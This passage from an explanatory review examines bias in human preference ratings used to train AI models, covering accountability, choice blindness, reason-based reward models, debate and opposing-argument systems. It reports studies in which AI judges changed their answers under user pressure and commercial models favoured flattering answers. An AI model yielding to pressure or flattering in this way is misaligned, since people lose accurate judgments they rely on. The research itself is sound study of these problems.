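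| Biased choices for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, the model got 42.4% right, so the adjusted training improved it even when five out of six choices were wrong. Its score on a general test of truthfulness barely changed. The smaller set, BRU, has 205 questions, of which only 21 were left for testing. On BRU, the model trained with the adjustment got 49.2% right, compared with about 10% for models trained with a fixed β.

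A judge that can tell which of two answers is biased could also label the pairs by itself. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but these comparisons don't show whether the simulated human ratings added anything to the judge's assessment.

The results also depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias in CogBias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which the judge performed close to chance, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues added random errors to the judge's estimates and found that the adjustments did more good than harm even when the judge was right only 57% of the time.

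Random errors are easier to correct than a bias the judge shares with the raters, since the judge would then be wrong in the same direction as they are. An AI judge trained on text from 1954 might treat sympathy for the lecturer as the bias, lower β for the raters who showed it and give the hostile majority even more weight. Modern judges are biased too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial models chose flattering answers far more often than people did. Horter and colleagues use 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to calibrate the judge, which reverses its estimates if it gets the bias backwards, but people don't agree on how to label examples involving "estate tax" and "death tax".

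Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying they do it only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. This is a good reason to limit the method to such cases.

### Raters who can see each other

*PairWise* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tries to change raters' own judgments, which the methods above leave alone. Two crowd workers label the same social media post at the same time, deciding whether it is political, which guidelines apply and why. Each can see the other's mouse movements, answers and political orientation. This is meant to make workers feel accountable to each other and so restrain their own bias. The paper sets out a plan to compare the system with other remedies, some of which hide the workers'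 politics, but it reports no results because the experiment was still in progress.

Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) tested something similar in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*. Workers judged whether political statements were fact or opinion. People tend to call such a statement factual if it suits their side. Some workers answered alone. Others answered alone first, then saw a partner's answer, discussed it with the partner for up to two minutes and gave a final answer. The researchers did not tell these workers their partner's politics.

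Among 331 workers, those paired with someone of opposite politics were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone or with a like-minded partner. With only 47 mixed pairs, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Partners also exchanged fewer than three messages per statement on average. In a related experiment on classifying images, some workers did not understand what their partner told them.

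Combining the answers of politically mixed raters who worked separately looks more promising in Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*. They asked 468 people to judge whether posts from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation campaign were political, then grouped the answers into teams of two or three per post. A majority vote did no better than individuals. Under a "one-yes" rule, which accepts a label if any member applies it, politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of being right compared with teams with the same politics.

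But the published figures don't fit that rule. If one yes is enough to label a post political, a team should catch at least as many political posts as its members do on average. The paper reports that individuals caught 67-69% of political posts, while one-yes teams caught only 35-41%. Unless something explains this gap, the result is weak evidence for mixed teams.

Letting raters see each other's answers also makes their agreement harder to interpret. Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs. If the second copies the first 30% of the time, they agree on about 74%. A developer who inferred accuracy from agreement would estimate that each was right 84% of the time instead of 75%. Collecting each rater's answer before revealing the other's, as Duan and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the developer can estimate accuracy from those initial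 answers.

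## What happens when people are asked to justify a choice

A developer can ask raters to explain their choices instead of showing them each other's answers. Writing a reason could slow raters down enough to notice a mistake, and could make them feel answerable to whoever reads it. It also gives a reviewer something to check besides the choice. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments that didn't involve AI, so applying the results to raters takes some care.

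### Slowing down to find a reason

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can make judgments worse comes from a study of strawberry jam. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five jams with those of trained experts. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. They all then rated the jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by two psychologists, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

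One explanation is that people don't know exactly why they like a jam. When they have to give reasons, they choose features that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, and give those features too much weight. Similarly, a rater comparing two jokes might find the short one funnier without knowing why, notice while writing down a reason that the long one has more detail, and switch to it.

The jam study was small, and most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so their memories of the tastes may have blurred. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to settle much. The MIT Press Reader extract describes failed replications of a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought, but mentions none of the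 jam study itself. In an experiment on the related claim with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they made the choice.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found that asking for reasons improved crowd workers' judgments. The workers decided whether a web page was relevant to somebody's search, for example for dogs to adopt. In one version of the task they only chose a label. In another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared their labels with those of official assessors:

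| Task | One worker's accuracy | Five workers' combined accuracy | Agreement between workers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65% | 86% | 0.61 |
| Label and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the copied excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came entirely from better labels. They suspect that asking for an excerpt discourages careless clicking, because finding a believable excerpt for a random label takes about as much work as doing the task properly. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, where people choose their own tasks, so careless workers may also have picked other ones.

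The figures for single workers are hard to reconcile with those for panels of five. If each worker is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five should be right about 76% of the time. McDonnell and colleagues report 86%, and say that a majority vote did about as well as their more elaborate method. The benefit for a single worker may therefore be smaller than 15 points. The comparison between panels of five, 86% and 92%, doesn't depend on the single-worker figures.

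Requiring an excerpt added little time for experienced workers. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds per page with an excerpt and 27 without, and the payment was five cents either way. They did about half the work but were only 8% of all workers, and they took longer to reach that pace when the task required an excerpt. Earlier researchers had found that collecting rationales roughly doubled the time that two trusted annotators took.

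In the jam experiment, students had to explain a taste, whereas in the web-page experiment, crowd workers had to point to evidence on the page. For RLHF, this suggests asking raters to copy the sentence that decided their choice instead of explaining why they preferred an answer. That would not catch every error. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed factual mistakes in assertive answers, and the evidence against a false claim is usually outside the answer.

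### Answering to an audience

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that the other person was liberal, told some that the person was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and half did so afterwards.

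Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing the innocent would score 3. In the table, opinions run from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal) and come from the people who wrote their thoughts first:

| Expected audience | Opinion | Complexity of thoughts written before the opinion | Complexity of thoughts written after it |
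|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Not knowing the audience's views made people think about more sides of an issue, presumably because they were trying to anticipate objections. People who knew the audience's views shifted towards them. Some of this shift may have been sincere, since it shrank when the researchers took people's private thoughts into account, though it did not disappear.

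Having to justify an opinion they had already given made people's thoughts simpler. They seem to have spent their effort defending what they had said. They knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, so the warning alone was not enough to produce balanced reasons.

The complexity score measures how many sides of an issue someone considers, and a person can consider several sides and still reach a bad conclusion. Even the highest average, 2.05, is low on a seven-point scale. The people with the most complex thoughts had nearly the same average opinion as those who answered anonymously. If raters behaved the same way, a developer would get more thoughtful reasons but probably much the same ratings.

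Tetlock and colleagues cite more encouraging earlier experiments, in which people who expected to justify their judgments were more willing to revise a first impression when the evidence changed, and less overconfident in predicting how others would behave. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that accountability reduces some biases, but only if people know before they judge that they will have to explain how they reached their judgment, and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's view tend to conform to it.

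Tetlock later told the journalist Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

A rating task could easily fail to meet the conditions in the review. The obvious time to ask for a reason is after the choice, when people are likely to defend what they have just done. Raters also have a fair idea of what their audience thinks, because the developer writes their instructions and may have hired them partly for agreeing with its researchers, as OpenAI did. A developer could instead ask raters for notes on both answers before they choose, and tell them that someone whose views they don't know will read the notes.

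### Reasons for choices people never made

Even a thoughtful reason may not be the real one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it had mattered.

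Raters who compare two answers side by side might have a similar bias towards one side of the screen, and asking them for reasons wouldn't reveal it. A developer could detect it by swapping the positions of the answers for half the raters.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. In one of their studies, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no difference to how moving students found the scene. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without it predicted almost exactly the same effect. So a reviewer may find a rater's reason convincing only because the reviewer would have guessed the same reason.

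The two psychologists acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some of the studies another influence could have mattered more than the one being tested. They had also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They accept that people are sometimes right about their reasons, when the real cause is also a plausible one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study doesn't justify the general distrust of introspection that many readers have taken from it.

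In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to demonstrate choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions that people mentioned later.

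When shown the wrong face, people explained their choice as confidently and in as much detail as when shown the face they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, so that choice still had some influence on their explanations. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards suggested people were not just too polite to say they had noticed.

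The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Choice blindness in a rating task

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with raters. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset Anthropic had collected for RLHF. After four of their choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next screen, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. One rater had chosen an answer connecting the name "morning star" with Venus. The swapped answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater called it "specific and accurate".

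Language models sorted the 200 reasons, followed by a manual check:

| What the rater wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| A reason that fits the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the swapped answer | 21% |
| A reason too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

Wu emphasises that raters failed to object to 91% of the swaps, but that figure overstates the problem. About a third of the reasons described the answer the rater had originally chosen, so some raters may have written from memory without reading the new screen closely. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended an answer the rater had rejected. The vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", would be no use to a reviewer even if sincere.

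Many of these raters probably had weak preferences, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raters with a clear preference might notice a swap more often.

An ordinary rating task doesn't swap the answers, so the developer keeps the rater's original choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the reasons raters give than about their ratings. A developer can't assume that a rater who writes a fluent reason for an answer preferred it, or even remembers which answer they chose.

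AI judges made a similar mistake less often. Wu had 15 language models compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The reasons the models had written were still available to them. When the models had given only a choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. So for some models, a written reason was useful as a record to refer back to.

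Pressure changed the models' answers much more often than misinformation did. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the typical model switched answers 91.4% of the time. These models were well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

### Reward models trained on reversed choices

Wu also tested how wrongly recorded choices affect a reward model. The test used 160,800 preference pairs from the same Anthropic dataset as training data, with between 10% and 50% of the choices reversed at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the choices were reversed for a small reward model, and when 32.6% were reversed for a larger one with 2 billion parameters.

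Accuracy changed much less, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the damage. The small model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of choices were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were reversed.

The choice formula predicts this pattern. If a share p of raters prefer answer A and a share s of all choices are then reversed, the new share for A is

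p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If 90% of raters prefer A and 16.3% of choices are reversed at random, A's share of the choices falls to 77% and the best-fitting score gap shrinks by nearly half, from 2.20 to 1.21. But A still gets the higher score, as it will whenever fewer than half the choices are reversed. Random reversals therefore behave like other random error, and averaging over more ratings helps.

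Reversed choices can still do harm. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick the best, and measured quality with the model trained on unreversed choices. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed choices grew, and it vanished at 50% because choices reversed half the time contain no information. Yet every reward model scored its picks higher when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

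Random error also strengthened the bias towards length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original choices to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed. Perhaps length is an easy pattern to learn, and the reward model relies on it more when the evidence about quality is weaker.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing them on the 30% with the largest. This is surprising because, under the choice formula, a wrong label changes the scores more on an obvious pair than on a close one. If other researchers confirm the result, careless choices between similar answers would be a bigger problem than they seem. But the experiment with people did not measure how often raters record the wrong choice, so it's unclear which of these levels of error, if any, resembles real data.

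### What a reviewer can check

McDonnell and colleagues also tested whether a reason helps someone else find mistakes. A second worker saw the web page and the first worker's label and excerpt, then either confirmed the label or changed it. One worker and one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, almost the same as five workers who gave only labels. With four reviewers, accuracy was 96%.

Review reportedly corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and added no new ones, which would raise accuracy from 78% to 96%. A single reviewer achieved much less, so the 82% figure seems to describe four reviewers together. The reviewers always saw an excerpt, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the excerpt and how much from a second look.

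A developer can also use excerpts to filter labels without a reviewer. When McDonnell and colleagues dropped labels whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts for the same page, the combined accuracy of five workers rose from 92% to 96%. This makes sense if accurate workers tend to find the same decisive passage, but it would be risky when raters share a bias. In 1954, most raters might have copied the sentence saying that the college should dismiss the Communist lecturer, and the filter would have removed the label of the rare rater who copied an argument about his teaching.

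Reasons can be especially useful when a reviewer doesn't know who is right. In a pilot study, crowd workers agreed with one researcher but not with the official labels, and the team never found out why. The researchers think they might have been able to explain the difference if the official assessors had also left excerpts.

### Two raters with convincing reasons

The rater in 1954 who thought a Communist lecturer would convert his students had a reason that colleagues would have accepted. More time to think might only have given the rater more reasons to dismiss the lecturer. Most people in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment held liberal opinions. Those who gave their opinion before writing down their thoughts listed more liberal thoughts (2.16 per issue) than those who wrote their thoughts first (1.72).

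It would also have been hard to make this rater answer to someone whose views the rater couldn't guess. Even without knowing the reviewer, the rater could have guessed that the reviewer disliked Communists and usually been right. To expose the double standard, someone would have had to change the question, as the reporters experiment did.

Partisan raters are easier to challenge because they know that many people disagree with them. Suppose a Democrat chooses "estate tax" because it is the name in the law, and a Republican chooses "death tax" because ordinary people understand it. Either reason could satisfy a colleague from the same party, but having to justify the choice to a reviewer whose party they don't know gives each rater a reason to consider the other side.

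Telling raters the reviewer's party could lead them to shift their answers toward that party's views. In the 1989 experiment, people who wrote their thoughts first gave opinions 0.69 points more liberal when they expected a liberal audience than when they answered anonymously. If all the reviewers were Democrats, Republican raters might start choosing "estate tax" as well. Raters would then disagree less, and a developer could mistake this for less bias.

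A reviewer could also test a reason by applying it to another case. If the Democrat cares about legal names, they should also prefer the legal name when it suits Republicans, as with the Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act, a 2003 law whose title many supporters of abortion rights reject. The reviewer could similarly test the Republican's preference for familiar words with a familiar phrase that Democrats favour. This test is a suggestion without experimental support. A rater who failed it might still be sincere, since people can believe a reason that had little to do with their choice.

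## Training on written reasons and showing raters both sides

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed showing raters a reason before they choose. They suspected that asking "do you prefer A or B?" mostly gets people's first impressions, and that asking "do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" might get more accurate answers.

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI models supply argument S by debating in front of a human judge, with training that rewards each model for winning. In their example, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if they hadn't thought of passports themselves.

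Debate could lead to fairer verdicts if the judge is willing to adjust when someone points out a bias, but a judge who likes hearing the bias confirmed would reward the model that confirms it. Irving and Askell didn't know which kind of judge most people would be, and models in 2019 couldn't debate well enough to find out, so they asked social scientists to run debates with people in all three roles. In one informal trial, two experts argued about a question in computer science, one of them lying. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. In a second debate, the judges could ask questions, and all of them identified the honest expert.

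Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether training makes people better judges, and whether someone who judges well on one subject also judges well on others. To measure this, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. But debate is meant for questions nobody knows the answer to, since a developer who knew the answer could train on it directly.

### Judges trained on their own reasons

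Reasons can also go into the training data. Some newer reward models write an assessment of both answers and then name the better one. Ye, Li and colleagues built an early example, Con-J, described in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024). A language model judged each preference pair several times and gave its reasons. The researchers treated judgments that matched the human rater's choice as good examples and the rest as bad ones, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the good ones. Some of the reasons justified a verdict the researchers had supplied, because they also told the model which answer had won and asked it to explain why, then told it the opposite and asked again.

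The researchers tested for bias using mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They had GPT-4o change the answers in part of the training data so that the correct one also had an irrelevant feature. For the length bias, GPT-4o added a restatement to the end of the correct answer. For the format bias, it put the correct answer in everyday language and the incorrect one in formal language. The researchers then tested the judges on ordinary pairs and on adversarial pairs, in which the incorrect answer had the feature instead.

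Con-J did significantly better on the adversarial pairs than a version trained without reasons once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the length bias. The two versions did about equally well on ordinary pairs, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no benefit from the reasons. Con-J also did better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same biased data.

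The reasons probably helped by drawing the judge's attention to something other than the added feature. If the correct answer is also the longer one in every training pair, a judge can match all the labels by looking only at length. Writing a reason that mentions a mistake in the multiplication gives the model practice in looking for mistakes. But a model wrote all of these reasons, using mathematics it already knew, so the experiment doesn't show that raters' own reasons would help. It is also unclear what a model would write about "estate tax" and "death tax", where there is no calculation to check.

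Even in mathematics, Con-J's reasons did not always match its verdicts. As its accuracy improved with training, GPT-4o rated Con-J's reasons as more correct but less consistent with the answers Con-J picked. In one case, Con-J chose the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but its reason described both answers as accurate.

### Reasons written by people

Some raters write down their reasons. The dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes professional annotators' comments on the answers they compared. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these comments in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* to train reward models that write an assessment before choosing between answers.

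They began by checking whether existing models chose the right answer for the right reason. Among correct choices, roughly 20-30% came with a flawed assessment. In one example, a model preferred an answer about the causes of the French Revolution because it had a better structure, and said both answers were factually correct. The human annotator had preferred the same answer because the other one contained historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. (Some people might call that a debatable interpretation instead of an error, so the annotator's reason may include an opinion too.)

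Wang and colleagues then changed what the training rewards. A model gets nothing for choosing the wrong answer, 1 point for choosing the right one, and a bonus if its main points are similar enough to the annotator's. Suppose the annotator made two main points and the model made three, one of which matches. The similarity score combines the share of the model's points that match (1/3) with the share of the annotator's points that the model found (1/2). It comes to 0.4, which is too low for the bonus because the score must be above 0.5. If two points matched, the score would be 0.8 and the model would get it.

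Two small models trained this way predicted annotators' choices better than models trained on the choices alone. This is the most direct evidence that reasons written by people can improve a reward model. But the test measured agreement with annotators from the same dataset, so a model could do better on it by learning their biases more accurately. Reasons could still correct some biases that a model picks up in training but the raters don't have. If a rater writes that an answer explains a disease well, the reward model should be less likely to learn to favor the answer's jargon. A good test would be to repeat Ye and colleagues' experiment with reasons written by raters.

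Reasons from people are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the reward on pairs that have no human comments. They report that this worked about as well as having comments for every pair.

A smaller experiment gives a reason for caution. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's routes. People chose the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model learned to predict both. Three people then compared the trained robots' routes without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred each version's routes, at two settings for how much the learned reward counted:

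| Reward model trained on | Lower weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or jumpy rewards | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons helped a lot, but a simple mathematical penalty without reasons did at least as well, and combining the two did no better than the penalty alone on this measure. The reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the reward model from fitting quirks in a small dataset. Shuffling the reasons among the comparisons would be an easy way to test this, because if the benefit remained, the content of the reasons would have had little to do with it.

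Some developers use reasons written by a model even when human-written ones are available. The training data for *RightDiff* (2026) include pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, but a large Qwen model wrote the reasons. The researchers discarded the model's analysis when its preferred answer differed from the one preferred in the dataset.

This would make it hard for reasons to expose a shared bias. In the example from 1954, a model that argued well for the balanced answer about the Communist lecturer would have contradicted the raters, and its argument would never have reached the training data. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that scores the quality of reasons as well as the verdict, but it also puts the recorded choice first. Each judgment gets a score of

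(O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

where O is 1 if the verdict matches the recorded choice and 0 if it doesn't, Q is the quality of the reasons, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the penalty in RLHF). If Q runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.5, the worst possible reason for the raters' choice scores 0.67 and the best possible reason against it scores 0.33. Wang and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it gives no reward for good reasons attached to the other answer. These rules make sense when the labels are mostly right. A developer worried about shared bias could have people read the strongest arguments against the recorded choices before throwing them away.

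### Crowd workers who read an opposing reason

Showing raters each other's reasons gives them a chance to change the recorded choice. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tried this in *MicroTalk* with crowd workers, who had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were not obvious, since holding national office counted as living in the country but working in a city did not count as living there. When a sentence mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state", a worker could argue that the phrase showed Bush held national office, so he must have lived in the United States.

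Some workers only answered the questions. Others answered, wrote a reason, read a reason for the opposite answer and then decided whether to change their minds:

| Workers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered only (51 people) | 59% |
| Gave reasons, first answers (116 people) | 66% |
| The same 116 people, after reading an opposing reason | 71% |

The second group did better even before reading anyone else's reasons. They gave each first answer before explaining it, so expecting to explain it may have made them more careful, as research on accountability would predict. Drapeau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the extra work had put off less careful people.

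They then built a system that asks the first worker who chooses each answer to give a reason, and shows that reason to workers who choose the opposite answer. For the same money, it got 84% of the answers right, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a method that also estimates each worker's reliability. Hiring more workers to vote improved accuracy very little, because the majority settled on an answer after three or four workers and was often wrong. A well-founded argument could overturn the majority, which a developer needs when raters share a bias.

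The size of the improvement is uncertain. There were only 20 test sentences, so 84% is about 17 of them. The right answer to all 20 was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have looked like an improvement. Three of the four researchers later worked on Chen, Bragg and colleagues' *Cicero* (2019), in which workers discuss their answers live. On a similar task, Chen and colleagues reported an improvement of 6.8 percentage points from earlier argument systems, less than the 12 points in the table, and 16.7 points from live discussion. In a word-guessing game, live discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

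Opposing reasons can also mislead people. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a bad argument as switched from wrong to right because of a good one. Arguments written by the researchers changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for workers' arguments, but the changes were not significantly more likely to be toward the right answer. Showing workers arguments for both answers before they chose didn't help in early trials.

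Selecting workers who wrote more complex sentences when explaining their practice answers did help. This group reached 78% accuracy after reading opposing reasons. Such a filter could be risky for political ratings because it would probably favour people with more schooling, and education made a large difference to tolerance of Communists in Stouffer's survey.

### When the AI is usually right

Raters who judge an AI model's answers may be reluctant to disagree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran two experiments in which people knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions, each with two possible answers, covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly.

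In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Without the arguments, people's final answers were 69% accurate, significantly worse than if they had accepted the AI's original answers. With the arguments, accuracy was 73%, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from showing them.

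The arguments did make people more sceptical. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would typically have moved to about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. People who saw both arguments were also significantly more accurate on questions the AI got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on questions it got right. However, they hadn't planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question on which the AI was wrong. People got the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, but in 20 of the 72 the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

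This extra scepticism might help less with a better model. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it raises accuracy by 12 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the AI is right. Average accuracy would then rise by about 2 points if the AI is right 75% of the time, but fall slightly if it is right 95% of the time. People may also find errors harder to spot in newer models. Many who overruled GPT-3.5 did so after catching it contradicting itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent. People who saw both arguments also judged their own chances of being right less accurately than those who didn't, probably because the latter trusted an AI that was usually right.

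In the second experiment, people had more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first of two waves, those with the list did significantly worse.

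Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. On the questions the AI got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People may therefore have confirmed several true details and taken them as support for a false conclusion, and a rater who checks an answer's facts could do the same.

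These results cover only two simple methods and older models, and they don't show that a full debate would fail. But they suggest that a developer should collect a rater's own view before revealing which answer an AI prefers.

### Arguments without an agreed answer

Drapeau and colleagues used known answers to test workers on practice questions, to choose the most accurate workers' reasons to show to others, and to check whether workers who changed their minds had moved to the right answer. Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that earlier studies like this one mostly assumed every disagreement can be resolved. Without known answers, a developer can count how many raters change their minds but can't tell whether their judgment has improved.

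Suppose 53% of raters prefer "estate tax", and everyone then reads a reason for the term they rejected. Suppose also that the case for "estate tax" comes from a skilled writer and persuades 46% of its opponents, while the case for "death tax" comes from an ordinary rater and persuades 20%. (Those are the rates at which workers changed their answers in MicroTalk, and nobody has measured them for political terms.) Support for "estate tax" rises to

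0.53 × 0.80 + 0.47 × 0.46 = 64%

If the skilled writer argues for "death tax" instead, support for "estate tax" falls to 38%. The developer would see a clearer majority in both cases, but the winning term would depend on who wrote better. Equally persuasive reasons would push opinion towards an even split, which would help if the majority was mistaken but would also weaken a sound majority.

Irving and Askell suggest a partial way to measure success on questions like these. In an experiment they cite, researchers sent employers about 5,000 job applications with names that sounded either White or African American. Otherwise identical applications got different response rates depending on the name. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. A researcher could test whether a debate makes the name matter less. Similarly,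 a developer could check whether reading both sides reduces the double standard raters apply to a Communist lecturer in America and a capitalist one in the Soviet Union. The developer wouldn't need to decide whether either lecturer should keep the job.

But raters have to see an opposing reason first, and in MicroTalk one appears only after some worker gives the opposite answer. If 89% of raters in 1954 had chosen to dismiss the Communist lecturer, matching Stouffer's survey, a panel of five would have been unanimous 56% of the time, and nobody on those panels would have read a reason for keeping him. A developer could guarantee an opposing reason by having a model write it, as Recchia and colleagues did, although a model trained on American newspapers from 1954 might not argue the lecturer's case well.
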